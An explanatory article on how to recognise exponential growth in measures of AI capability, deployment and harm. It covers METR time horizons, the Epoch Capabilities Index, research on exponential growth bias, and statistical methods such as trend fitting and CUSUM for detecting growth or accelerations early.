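# Detecting exponential growth in AI capabilities and harms early enough to act, and how trend extrapolation misleads decision-makers

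## What does a constant doubling time mean, and why is the growth hard to see early?

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same factor in every equal period. Bacteria in a fresh culture, debt under compound interest, and infections in a population without immunity all grow this way, at least for a time. Some measures of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do have grown this way since 2019. This makes planning difficult for regulators, companies that build or buy AI systems, and anyone who would have to deal with misuse or accidents, because an exponentially growing quantity is small for most of its history, and once it is large there may be little time left to prepare. It may also stop growing before it becomes large.

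The usual way to state the pace is the doubling time, T: the time the quantity takes to double. Starting from a value y₀, the quantity after a time t is

y(t) = y₀ · 2^(t/T)

A quantity with a constant doubling time doubles over each period of that length, so after ten periods it is 1,024 times its starting value. People more often hear a growth rate, the percentage added per period. A rate r, written as a fraction, converts to a doubling time by T = ln 2 / ln(1 + r), where ln is the natural logarithm, so growth of 10% a month means a doubling time of 7.3 months. Two measurements are enough for a rough estimate if the growth rate between them was steady. For example, if incidents rise from 30 to 120 a month over eight months, they have doubled twice, so T is four months.

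Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, but it can be slow. An economy that grows by 2% a year grows exponentially, with a doubling time of 35 years. The doubling time does not depend on size, so a rise from 3 cases to 6 takes as long as a rise from 3 million to 6 million.

### One series on two scales

Suppose a weed doubles its area every day and fills a pond on day 30. It covers half the pond on day 29, a quarter on day 28 and an eighth on day 27. The table gives the height of the curve on two charts, each 30 centimetres tall. On the linear chart, height is proportional to the area covered, while on the logarithmic chart, each doubling adds one centimetre.

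| Day | Share of pond covered | Height on linear chart | Height on logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000001% | under 0.001 cm | 0 cm |
| 10 | 0.0001% | under 0.001 cm | 10 cm |
| 20 | 0.1% | 0.03 cm | 20 cm |
| 25 | 3% | 0.9 cm | 25 cm |
| 27 | 12.5% | 3.75 cm | 27 cm |
| 28 | 25% | 7.5 cm | 28 cm |
| 29 | 50% | 15 cm | 29 cm |
| 30 | 100% | 30 cm | 30 cm |

On the linear chart, the largest value sets the scale, and each doubling takes up half the height of the next. The last three doublings fill seven-eighths of the chart's height, while the first twenty raise the line by less than the width of a pencil stroke. The line therefore looks flat until it seems to take off around day 26, even though the weed's doubling time never changes. A chart drawn on day 20, with that day's value at the top, would have the same shape, with an equally sudden take-off around day 16.

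Taking logarithms of the formula gives log₂ y(t) = log₂ y₀ + t/T, which is a straight line with slope 1/T. On a logarithmic chart, early doublings are therefore as visible as late ones, and a change in the doubling time changes the slope. But the chart needs early data, which are often missing. On day 10, the weed in a pond of 100 square metres covers about one square centimetre, and nobody would find it. The chart also does not mark the size of the pond, so a line extended with a ruler will continue past the point where the weed covers the whole pond.

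### Four growth paths

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. Exponential growth keeps the doubling time constant. In superexponential growth the doubling time itself gets shorter. An S-curve starts out nearly exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Its standard form is the logistic curve, with ceiling K and inflection point t₀, the moment when the quantity reaches half the ceiling and the curve stops steepening:

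y(t) = K / (1 + 2^(−(t − t₀)/T))

Long before t₀ the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the formula reduces to exponential growth with doubling time T.

In the next table, all four paths start at 1 and reach about 2 after a year. Each doubling on the superexponential path takes 10% less time than the previous one, and the S-curve has a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Superexponential | S-curve |
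|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 96 | 24 |
| 9 | 10 | 512 | 3.8 million | 84 |

In year 3, a modest measurement error could make the last three columns indistinguishable, and it is hard to know whether data can separate them before the S-curve bends. By year 9, their values are far apart. The superexponential path in this example passes every finite value before year 10, because its shrinking doubling times add up to only ten years. No real quantity can do that, so growth of this kind must stop following this pattern at some point.

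### What the measures of AI capability can show

The most common measure is the benchmark score, the percentage of a fixed set of questions or tasks that an AI model gets right. A score cannot double for long, because one that starts at 1% reaches 64% after six doublings, and a seventh would take it past 100%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that models come so close to the maximum that their scores can barely rise further.

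The trouble begins before the maximum. In Epoch AI's data GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of March 2023, scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 1% on a mock version of the AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians. One test was nearly used up and the other had barely begun to register. On the mock AIME, OpenAI's GPT-4o of November 2024 scored 6%, its o1 of December 2024 scored 73%, and its GPT-5 of August 2025 scored 91%. Read as a trend, that is an explosion followed by a near standstill. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, model the pattern with the formula

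score = σ(α · (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the difficulty of the benchmark, α a slope particular to the benchmark, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If capability rises steadily, the score traces an S-curve, and the levelling-off belongs to the test. A flat score near 100% is therefore no evidence that progress has slowed.

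The time horizon avoids the percentage scale. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, developed the method at METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, which take people between one second and 30 hours. Choosing the shell script from a list of four file names takes three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the length of the task; for 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate it. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. For every model the researchers fitted a curve to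 its successes and failures:

probability of success = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve, and in this study it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

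The time horizon measures task difficulty, even though it is expressed as a length of time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading it as the time a system can work unattended; AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can complete. Success rates also vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a horizon of about two hours does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

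The horizons also show the pond problem in AI. Kwa and colleagues put GPT-2, released in 2019, at two seconds and o3, released in 2025, at 110 minutes, a rise of nearly twelve doublings. Almost eleven of those doublings took place below one hour, which the researchers give as roughly the length of the shortest task that could be an economically relevant project by itself. For most of that period, someone who asked only whether AI could do a useful piece of software work would have answered no each time and seen no trend.

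A time horizon has no built-in maximum, but the tasks used to estimate it limit how high it can be measured. METR regards readings above 16 hours as unreliable on its 2026 task set. Estimates become more uncertain well below that level. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's 12-hour estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

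Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially, but they object to treating each doubling as an equal gain in ability. They reanalysed METR's data and estimated how hard each task is for AI models, separately from how long it takes a person. Difficulty barely rises between tasks that take a person about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on a logarithmic chart.

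In the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single score per model. It uses the formula of Ho and colleagues to estimate each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models that were tested on several of them, so a harder benchmark can take over when an old one saturates. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary (Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150), and the scale has no maximum. The three models that scored 6%, 73% and 91% on the mock AIME have ECI scores of about 129, 141 and 150, so the two gains are similar in size on this scale.

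Epoch AI intends the ECI as a linear scale, on which ten points mean the same anywhere. At its launch a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues give the conversion for the original, unscaled capability number C:

time horizon = e^(3.69·C − 4.58)

GPT-4, with C = 1.60, has a calculated horizon of just under 4 minutes, and GPT-5, with C = 2.65, has one of about three hours. The same progress is a straight line when measured in C and an exponential curve when measured in hours. The claim that "AI is growing exponentially" is therefore incomplete without a named quantity. The horizon at least has a meaning outside the statistics, because it is measured in hours of human work. ECI points have no such meaning, so a planner has to translate them into something that matters before using them to set a limit.

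### Capability, deployment and harm

All these measures concern capability, which is what a system can do in a test. Deployment is how much people use the system and how much work they hand to it. Harm is the damage that follows. There is no good reason why the three should have the same doubling time, but planners often take a trend in one as a trend in the others.

METR (2026), in a note by one of the researchers behind the time horizon, explains why doubling the horizon does not double automation. Some tasks are worth handing over only at a success rate of 98% or more. And if a system needs half as many human interventions, each remaining one will probably take longer, because the failures become more complex. Companies must also trust the systems, and Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new capability record alone will not persuade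 them to let the systems work unsupervised. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extensions of METR's trend would imply. This series covers only four months at one company, but it measures actual work, which the benchmarks do not. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend to horizons of a working day, week, month and year, but is careful to label the resulting dates an extrapolation, not a forecast of when AI will replace software products.

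Harm depends on capability, deployment and defences. Total harm equals the number of uses multiplied by the average harm per use, so the growth rates of the two add. If use doubles every six months and harm per use doubles every twelve, total harm doubles every four months (1/6 + 1/12 = 1/4). If better safeguards instead halve the harm per use every six months, total harm stays flat even though use keeps doubling. A planner who watches only capability would miss the difference between these two cases.

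Like a benchmark score, the share of firms that use AI cannot exceed 100%, but the number of tasks each firm hands over to AI can keep rising long after the share reaches that limit.

People can make two opposite mistakes with any of these quantities. On day 20 the weed covers a thousandth of the pond, and an owner who looks only at that figure will leave it alone, even though it will cover the whole pond after ten more doublings. The opposite mistake is to assume that the doubling will continue indefinitely, which leads to the impossible prediction that the weed will cover eight times the pond's area by day 33. A planner can easily make both mistakes, dismissing a count of AI harms because it is low and projecting a capability trend as if nothing could slow it.

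## Why do people underestimate growth that doubles?

The pond owner who leaves the weed alone on day 20 is making a common mistake. Psychologists call it exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how large a repeatedly doubling quantity will become, and have studied it for half a century. Meikle (2018), in *Unaware or Unaccepting*, traces the research to Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), whose participants underestimated the growth of pollution by a wide margin, whether they worked from tables or graphs. Stango and Zinman (2009) studied the bias in household finance, where it makes people underestimate how much compound interest will increase their savings and debts. They define it as a "pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively" (quoted in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*), which implies that people underestimate growth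 because they add where they should multiply.

### How large is the error?

Meikle asked 455 Americans to guess, without calculating, what one dollar in a bank account would grow to. He recruited them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, as did several of the researchers below. At 10% annual interest, 61% guessed too low for year 20 and 79% for year 40. At 50%, 98% guessed too low for year 20, and everyone did for year 40. When the dollar doubled every year, the right answer for year 20 was about $1.05 million and the median error was $1.03 million, so the typical participant missed nearly all of the growth.

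In March 2020, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar showed 334 Mechanical Turk workers in 43 countries three real weekly COVID-19 case counts from unnamed countries and asked them to predict the next two (*Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, 2020). Workers earned a small bonus for coming within 5%. In the early phase of the outbreaks, the median predictions were 521 for week four and 1,081 for week five, while the true counts averaged 1,540 and 9,189.

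The error is the share of the growth since week three that a prediction misses, measured on a logarithmic scale. The median error was 42% for week four and 46% for week five. These errors are larger than the percentages suggest. If cases quadruple in a week, which is two doublings, someone who misses 42% of the growth expects only 1.16 doublings, so they predict that cases will multiply by 2.2 instead of 4.

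In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans to guess the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. They underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%, a larger error than they made about the number of cases.

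### Do people really add?

In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) told students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering, that 974 people had a disease and that cases were growing by 26% a day. They then asked how many cases there would be in 30 days. The right answer is about a million. Adding 26% of the original 974 each day gives about 8,600. The median answer was 15,000, which is much closer to the result of adding than to the right answer, but still higher than adding would give.

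Banerjee and colleagues found the same thing by comparing slopes. In the early-phase data, the true curve was 5.9 times as steep between weeks four and five as in the week before. That ratio was 2.0 in the median predictions and would be 1 on a straight line. People therefore expected growth to speed up, but by far too little. The straight-line account is a good first approximation, but its error matters for planning because someone who knows that AI progress is accelerating can still greatly underestimate it.

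Knowledge and experience protect people from this bias less than one would hope. Schonger and Sele report that awareness of the bias did not keep their students from drastically underestimating growth. Lammers and colleagues cite earlier work that found the bias among people with mathematical training and people used to dealing with growth processes. Banerjee and colleagues found that participants from countries with more than a thousand cases made larger errors than those from countries with fewer than a hundred, a result they call perplexing.

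### Better questions and better charts

The wording of the question makes a large difference. Schonger and Sele gave four groups of students, 459 in all, the same scenario in different words. When told that cases grew "26% a day", 90% of students underestimated the number after 30 days. That fell to 67% with the equivalent "doubles every 3 days", and the median answer rose from 15,000 to 256,000. The other two groups estimated how long it would take to reach a million cases, and their median answer was 30 days, which is correct.

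The last version is much easier because every doubling adds the same amount of time, so the habit of adding gives the right result. Going from 974 cases to a million takes ten doublings, which at three days each is 30 days. The benefit of slowing the disease also became clearer. Students who were given growth rates and asked how many infections hygiene and distancing would prevent gave a median answer of 8,600, while the true figure was about 986,000. Students who were given doubling times and asked how much time the measures would gain gave a median answer of 50 days, which was again correct.

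Lammers and colleagues tried two other ways to correct the bias. They gave a second group of participants a three-sentence warning that people tend to imagine steady growth and that US cases were doubling every three days, which made their guesses more accurate. In a third study, everyone received the current count and the doubling time and guessed the number of cases 15 days ahead. Those who first guessed four intermediate values, three days apart, gave final estimates 173% higher than those who guessed only the final number. Earlier attempts to correct the bias had mostly failed, and the researchers suspect that theirs worked because the virus threatened the participants personally. If so, the same methods may work less well on a regulator looking at a chart of AI incidents.

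How much people underestimate growth depends on whether they see numbers or a graph, and on how the graph is drawn. Banerjee and colleagues gave some participants case counts as numbers and others the same counts as a graph, and those who saw numbers made smaller errors. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of an invented epidemic and asked for the count on day 30. With average daily growth of 31% or 34%, volunteers underestimated less with a logarithmic chart than with a linear one. At higher rates, the logarithmic chart had a clear advantage only over linear charts whose vertical axis ran up to 10,000, which makes an early epidemic look flat. A chart might need such an axis if it also had to fit a country with a more advanced outbreak.

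*Is my visualization better than yours?* (Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues, 2023) argues convincingly that studies of logarithmic charts disagree because reading a chart and predicting from it are separate tasks. The researchers tested 95 students in Vilnius, about half in computer science and the rest in foreign languages. When asked to read off the number of cases on a given day, 86% answered correctly from the linear chart and 42% from the logarithmic one. Many took the midpoint between 100 and 1,000 on the logarithmic chart to be 500, when it is about 300. When asked which of two countries a third would come to resemble, 60% were right with the linear chart and 96% with the logarithmic one. Their numerical predictions were too low with the linear chart and too high with the logarithmic one. The computer science students did better than the language students only after both groups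 had a short lesson, which helped the computer science students more.

None of these experiments compared a logarithmic chart with a plain list of numbers, so they don't show which works better. A planner can print both, because the chart makes a steady growth rate visible and the numbers keep readers from misjudging the axis.

Perceiving growth more accurately does not always change which measures people support. In the studies by Lammers and colleagues, the warning and the stepwise guesses also raised support for social distancing, and *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* reports a similar effect from short lessons in Germany. But *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* found that the choice of scale did not affect support for confinement.

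### Unaware or unwilling?

People may reject a high forecast because they fail to calculate how growth compounds, or because they understand the result and dislike it. Meikle and Bonner argue in *Unaware and Unaccepting*, a 2024 article, that both happen with AI. Their two experiments had several hundred American participants, according to the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*. In one question, they asked people to imagine that AI matches human intelligence in 20 years and to say how positive they felt about that future. Participants tended to reject unwelcome consequences of rapid progress even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves.

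Meikle's earlier dissertation shows how an experiment can separate growth bias from reluctance to accept an upsetting conclusion. He asked 802 people how many times more intelligent humans are than computers, or the reverse, and by what percentage computers improve each year. He then did the compounding for them and asked them to rate their agreement with the result from 1 to 7, so growth bias could not lower the ratings. For example, someone who answered that humans are a thousand times more intelligent and that computers improve by 50% a year was told that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans in 50 years. A second group answered the same questions about chimpanzees, becausehardly anyone would presumably be upset by computers surpassing them. Average agreement was 4.54 for chimpanzees and 4.29 for humans. Among participants who had chosen growth of 50% a year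 or more, it was 4.89 for chimpanzees and 4.31 for humans.

The design is clever, but the effect is small. Both averages for humans are above the midpoint of the scale, so participants leaned towards accepting the conclusion on average. The two groups could also choose different starting points and so rate different claims. Meikle concedes that some participants may not have believed that human and computer intelligence belong on one scale.

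In his next, cleaner experiment, he asked 639 people whether computers and robots would be able to do most human tasks by 2060, along with three similar statements. Agreement averaged 4.16 for the statements alone, 4.15 when they ended with a pleasant consequence such as freedom to pursue one's passions, and 3.66 when they ended with an unpleasant one such as mass unemployment. In a further experiment with 909 people, he found no sign that growth bias gets worse when the consequences are unwelcome.

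In a coronavirus study by Lammers and colleagues, conservatives perceived slower growth than liberals did, at a time when President Trump was playing down the outbreak. Difficulty with arithmetic alone would not explain this difference.

### Do specialists do better?

Specialists have often underestimated AI progress too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest held by Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, in which professional superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, predicted AI scores on two difficult benchmarks. They underestimated the progress, and forecasters did so again in a follow-up contest for 2023. Experts in the field were further off than the forecasters.

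In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander grades two surveys in which Katja Grace asked AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. The 352 researchers who replied in 2016 did well. Their median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six, and one of their most confident mistakes was expecting AI to have beaten the best humans at the video game Angry Birds by 2023. The answers to the same questions in 2022 were much worse. Nine milestones came before their median dates. No milestone could be late yet, because every median date was 2024 or later and Alexander was writing in 2023. But the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early, and eight out of 32 is far more than should happen at those odds.

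Growth bias probably does not explain this. Some of the milestones had already been reached when the researchers forecast them. In 2022 they expected AI to beat poker professionals in 2027, but a system had done so in 2019. Alexander suspects that people name a number of years away that sounds reasonable, whatever year they are asked. The expected date for the typical milestone moved three years later between the two surveys, although AI had advanced quickly. In 2016, the expected date for machines that outperform humans at everything was 2061 or 2138, depending on the question's wording, which does not suggest that anyone was extrapolating a trend.

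In a more recent forecast, from 2026, the median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) expected the 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. It had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes in May, so the forecast left room for only 10% growth over the remaining seven months, far slower than the growth until then.

FRI's earlier tournament, in 2022, is harder to judge. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI and other risks. Hadshar, in an analysis written with FRI, compared their answers with the figures Epoch AI used to model when transformative AI will arrive. Epoch AI assumed that spending on the largest training runs would grow by 34% to 91% a year, doubling roughly every one to two and a half years. The superforecasters' range was 6% to 11%, doubling every 7 to 11 years, and the experts' was 6% to 20%. For the yearly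 improvement in algorithms, the superforecasters' whole range was below Epoch AI's, and the experts' range barely overlapped with it.

These forecasts are low, but they have not been proven wrong. Epoch AI's figures were extrapolations, some of them from research that appeared after the tournament, and the forecasts of spending growth are averages up to 2050. If a training run cost $60 million in 2024 and that cost grew by 91% a year, it would exceed a quadrillion dollars by 2050, many times what the world produces in a year. A forecaster who expects much slower growth over those 26 years may have done the arithmetic correctly.

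Some forecasters certainly understood doubling but still expected growth to slow. One team correctly calculated that if image-recognition algorithms kept improving at the pace that had made them 44 times more efficient in seven years, they would become another 222 times more efficient by 2030. Forecasters on another team replied that such a rate "is often very hard to sustain". Others pointed to a shortage of training text, or to a spending trend that would soon exceed the budgets of the largest companies. Such expectations can turn out wrong, but teaching forecasters about doubling times would not correct them.

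One of Hadshar's results does resemble the behavior of Meikle's participants. She fed the superforecasters' low estimates into Epoch AI's model, which gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined by a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 15%. The superforecasters had said 3.75% when asked directly. For the experts, the model gave 65%, and their direct answer was 16%. Both groups may have been unwilling to accept the conclusion, but unlike Meikle's participants they had supplied only some of the premises, and it is quite possible that they thought the model was wrong.

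### From individuals to institutions

Most of the experiments measure what one person guesses within minutes, and several told participants not to calculate. Institutions have spreadsheets and analysts, and both the UK government in March 2020 and the agencies whose solar forecasts were too low year after year had people who could compound a growth rate. Meikle acknowledges that people who assess technology need not rely on intuition, and none of these researchers tested a ministry, a regulator or a company board. Banerjee and colleagues did find that participants with a larger bias reported taking fewer precautions against the virus, but they do not claim that one caused the other.

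Intuition can still matter when people decide which numbers to run calculations on and whether to believe the results. Hutzler and colleagues doubt that politicians will rely on scientific advice that contradicts their gut feeling. That is plausible, though their experiment did not test it.

An institution can easily reduce arithmetic mistakes by asking its analysts when a measure will cross a given level instead of how high it will be in two years. If an official then rejects the date, it makes sense to ask for the reason in writing. Later data can show whether a supposed limit on spending or training text was real, but they are little help in testing an objection that the date just seemed too soon.

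## How early can doubling, or a change in its pace, be detected in noisy data?

To work out when a measure will cross a given level, an analyst needs its doubling time. Counting the doublings between two readings gives the right answer only if growth is steady and the readings are exact. Readings of AI capability are inexact and infrequent, so a doubling time estimated from a handful of them can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

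### Fitting a line

The basic method is to fit a straight line to the base-2 logarithms of the readings by least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. If the line's slope is b doublings per month, the doubling time is 1/b months.

The standard error of the slope shows how far off it is likely to be:

SE(b) = σ / √(Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

Here σ is the typical scatter of the readings around the line, in doublings, tᵢ is the date of each reading and t̄ is the average date. For n readings spaced evenly over a span S, this becomes

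SE(b) = (σ / S) · √(12(n − 1) / (n(n + 1)))

Doubling the span halves the error. Doubling the number of readings within the same span, from six to twelve, reduces it by only 23%.

Suppose a capability doubles every four months, so the true slope is 0.25 doublings per month, and each model release gives one reading with a noise standard deviation (σ) of half a doubling. A typical reading is too high or too low by a factor of 1.4. With six releases over twelve months, the standard error of the slope is 0.05. The 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors to either side, rather than the usual 1.96, because the analyst must estimate σ from only six readings. The table shows the intervals for cases in which the fitted slope equals the true one.

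| Releases | Span | 95% interval for the slope | 95% interval for the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 months | −0.03 to 0.53 | 1.9 months to no growth at all |
| 6 | 12 months | 0.11 to 0.39 | 2.6 to 9 months |
| 12 | 12 months | 0.16 to 0.34 | 3.0 to 6.1 months |
| 6 | 24 months | 0.18 to 0.32 | 3.1 to 5.5 months |

Half a doubling is a realistic amount of noise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists METR's time horizon for GPT-5 as 137 minutes, with an interval from 67 to 271, which corresponds to a standard error of about half a doubling. The standard error for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out three months later, is 0.9 of a doubling. Some of this error is common to all models because they attempt the same tasks, and that part moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

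With six readings and this much noise, the interval typically excludes zero growth once the readings span about 1.7 doublings. That takes seven months if the doubling time is four months, and less than two months if it is one month. Fast growth is quicker to confirm but leaves less time to act. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month. If those figures are no noisier than the ones in the example, one quarter's data would be enough to establish growth.

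A change of pace is much harder to establish, because it requires comparing two uncertain slopes. If the doubling time falls from eight months to four, the slope rises from 0.125 to 0.25 doublings per month. With six releases in the year before the change and six in the year after, the standard error of the difference is 0.07. The rise of 0.125 is less than twice the standard error, so even after a full year a statistician would probably not accept that progress had sped up.

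### Watching for a change as readings arrive

An impatient analyst might refit the line after every release and announce a change as soon as the result looks significant. But each new test is another chance to be fooled, so the false alarm rate will be higher than the 5% that a single test allows. Sequential methods take this into account. The best known is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page devised in the 1950s for quality control in factories. For a capability trend it works like this:

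1. Extend the old trend to forecast the next reading.
2. Subtract the forecast from the actual reading and divide by σ. The result, z, is the surprise in units of ordinary noise.
3. Subtract a small allowance k, often 0.5, and add the remainder to a running sum. If the sum falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold h.

The new sum is max(0, old sum + z − k). The allowance k keeps ordinary noise from piling up, but a run of moderately high readings can set off the alarm even if none is remarkable alone.

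With the same change in doubling time from eight months to four, and a release every two months, each release is on average another quarter of a doubling, or half a unit of noise, above the old forecast. The surprises are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on, and the running sum goes 0, 0.5, 1.5, 3, 5, 7.5. The next table shows when the sum crosses three thresholds. It also shows how often noise alone would cross them, based on a standard approximation for independent, normally distributed errors.

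| Threshold h | Alarm after the change | Average time between false alarms, one measure | The same for 20 independent measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | 6.5 years | 4 months |
| 4 | 10 months | 56 years | 3 years |
| 6 | 12 months | 430 years | 21 years |

A lower threshold shortens the detection delay, the time between a change and its detection, but noise causes more false alarms. In this example, raising the threshold enough to make false alarms roughly eight times rarer adds only two months to the delay, because the gap between the readings and the old forecast keeps widening.

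The calculation assumes that the old slope is known exactly, but the slope of a real trend has to be estimated. An error in that estimate also produces a widening gap, which an analyst cannot tell from a real change using the running sum. With a standard error of 0.05 doublings a month, as in the twelve-month example, the forecast could easily be off by 0.4 of a doubling after eight months from this cause alone. The measure can also change. METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones for its 2026 estimates, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report on moving the ECI to a new statistical model. After such a revision, an analyst should recalculate the old readings before looking for a change in slope.

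### Growth that is still rare

With far more data, exponential growth can itself be used to look for unknown threats, such as new pathogens. An ordinary laboratory test looks for a known virus, but metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, such as a city's wastewater, so it also picks up organisms that nobody has described. A dangerous organism is hard to recognise among millions of harmless sequences. But when a virus spreads through a population without immunity, its share of the sample doubles at a steady pace, and a computer can search for that pattern without knowing what the virus is. In 2021, researchers proposed a worldwide network for this purpose, the Nucleic Acid Observatory.

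Suppose a laboratory reads a billion fragments a week, and a new virus accounts for one of them in the first week and doubles weekly. After five weeks the counts are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. If the virus were equally common every week, the chance that 16 or more of its 31 fragments would fall in the last week would be about 1 in 11,000. That would be convincing if the laboratory checked only one sequence, but if it checks ten million, it should expect about 900 such results by chance. In the sixth week the virus adds 32 fragments, and the corresponding chance falls to about 1 in 2 billion, so the laboratory should expect almost no false alarms. The virus still makes up only 32 billionths of that week's sample.

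Actual counts vary more than this because of rain, differences between batches and seasonal changes, and some harmless organisms also multiply for a while. The laboratory would have to check an alarm against samples from other places. Anyone who monitors hundreds of categories of AI incidents will also get chance alarms, usually with far fewer counts to help resolve them.

### A simulated acceleration in AI

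Ho and colleagues tested how soon a sudden acceleration in AI progress would show up in benchmark scores, using simulated data so that they knew when the acceleration began and how large it was. In their example settings, 600 models appear over ten years, and each has scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. Capability rises along a straight line until the start of 2027, when some or all of the models begin to improve two, four or eight times as fast. The detection program estimates the models' capabilities from the benchmark scores alone, then fits a line with one bend to the frontier models, placing the bend wherever it fits best. It reports an acceleration if the slope after the bend is more than a set multiple of the slope before it.

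With moderate noise, the program detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months when all models sped up. Larger accelerations made surprisingly little difference to detection time. Noise had the largest effect. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

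Two to three months is much quicker than the earlier calculations suggest, and the simulation's settings explain much of the difference. It includes 60 models a year, though not all are at the frontier. The example value for the noise is about one month's progress at the pace the researchers measured, or roughly a quarter of a doubling in time horizon. The paper's formula also adds noise only to models released before the acceleration. If the program did the same, detection was easier than it would be with real data.

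The program was also quick because it often raised false alarms. In simulations without any acceleration, it reported one in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations for closer study.

Bayes' rule gives the value of one such alarm. Let p be the probability, before the alarm, that an acceleration has begun, d the chance that the program detects a real one, and f the false alarm rate. Then

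P(acceleration, given an alarm) = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

If p is 10%, d is 90% and f is the average of 38%, the result is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.342), or 21%. The alarm doubles the probability of an acceleration, but it is still almost four times as likely to be false as real. With the lowest false alarm rate, 14%, the result would be 42%, and with the highest, 54%, it would be 16%. With the average rate, someone who already considered an acceleration 30% likely would arrive at 50%.

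On the same assumptions, the absence of an alarm is more informative, because it lowers the probability from 10% to under 2%. Two alarms from independent measures would together raise it to 38%, and three would raise it to 60%. But the main measures of AI capability are not independent, since they are based on largely the same models and often similar tasks. Where to set the threshold also depends on how much a false alarm would harm the person who acts on it.

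### The break of 2024

Ho and colleagues also ran the program on real scores from 2023 onwards. It placed the bend in April 2024, with capability rising by 0.352 units a year before and 0.689 after. That is a 1.95-fold acceleration, just under the paper's threshold of 2, so it did not count as a detection. The data are too noisy for the difference between 1.95 and 2 to matter to a planner. When they included the sparser results from before 2023, the program found an acceleration of about 1.7 times in mid-2024.

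In a separate analysis of data to December 2025, Epoch AI found nearly the same date. The analysis covers 149 models, of which only 17 set a new record on the ECI on release. The researchers tried 5,000 dates for the bend, and 8 April 2024 fitted best, with the index rising by 8.3 points a year before then and 15.5 after. They then randomly resampled the data many times and repeated the fit. In 90% of these repetitions, the bend fell between March 2023 and August 2024, and the rate after it was between 1.3 and 3.1 times the rate before.

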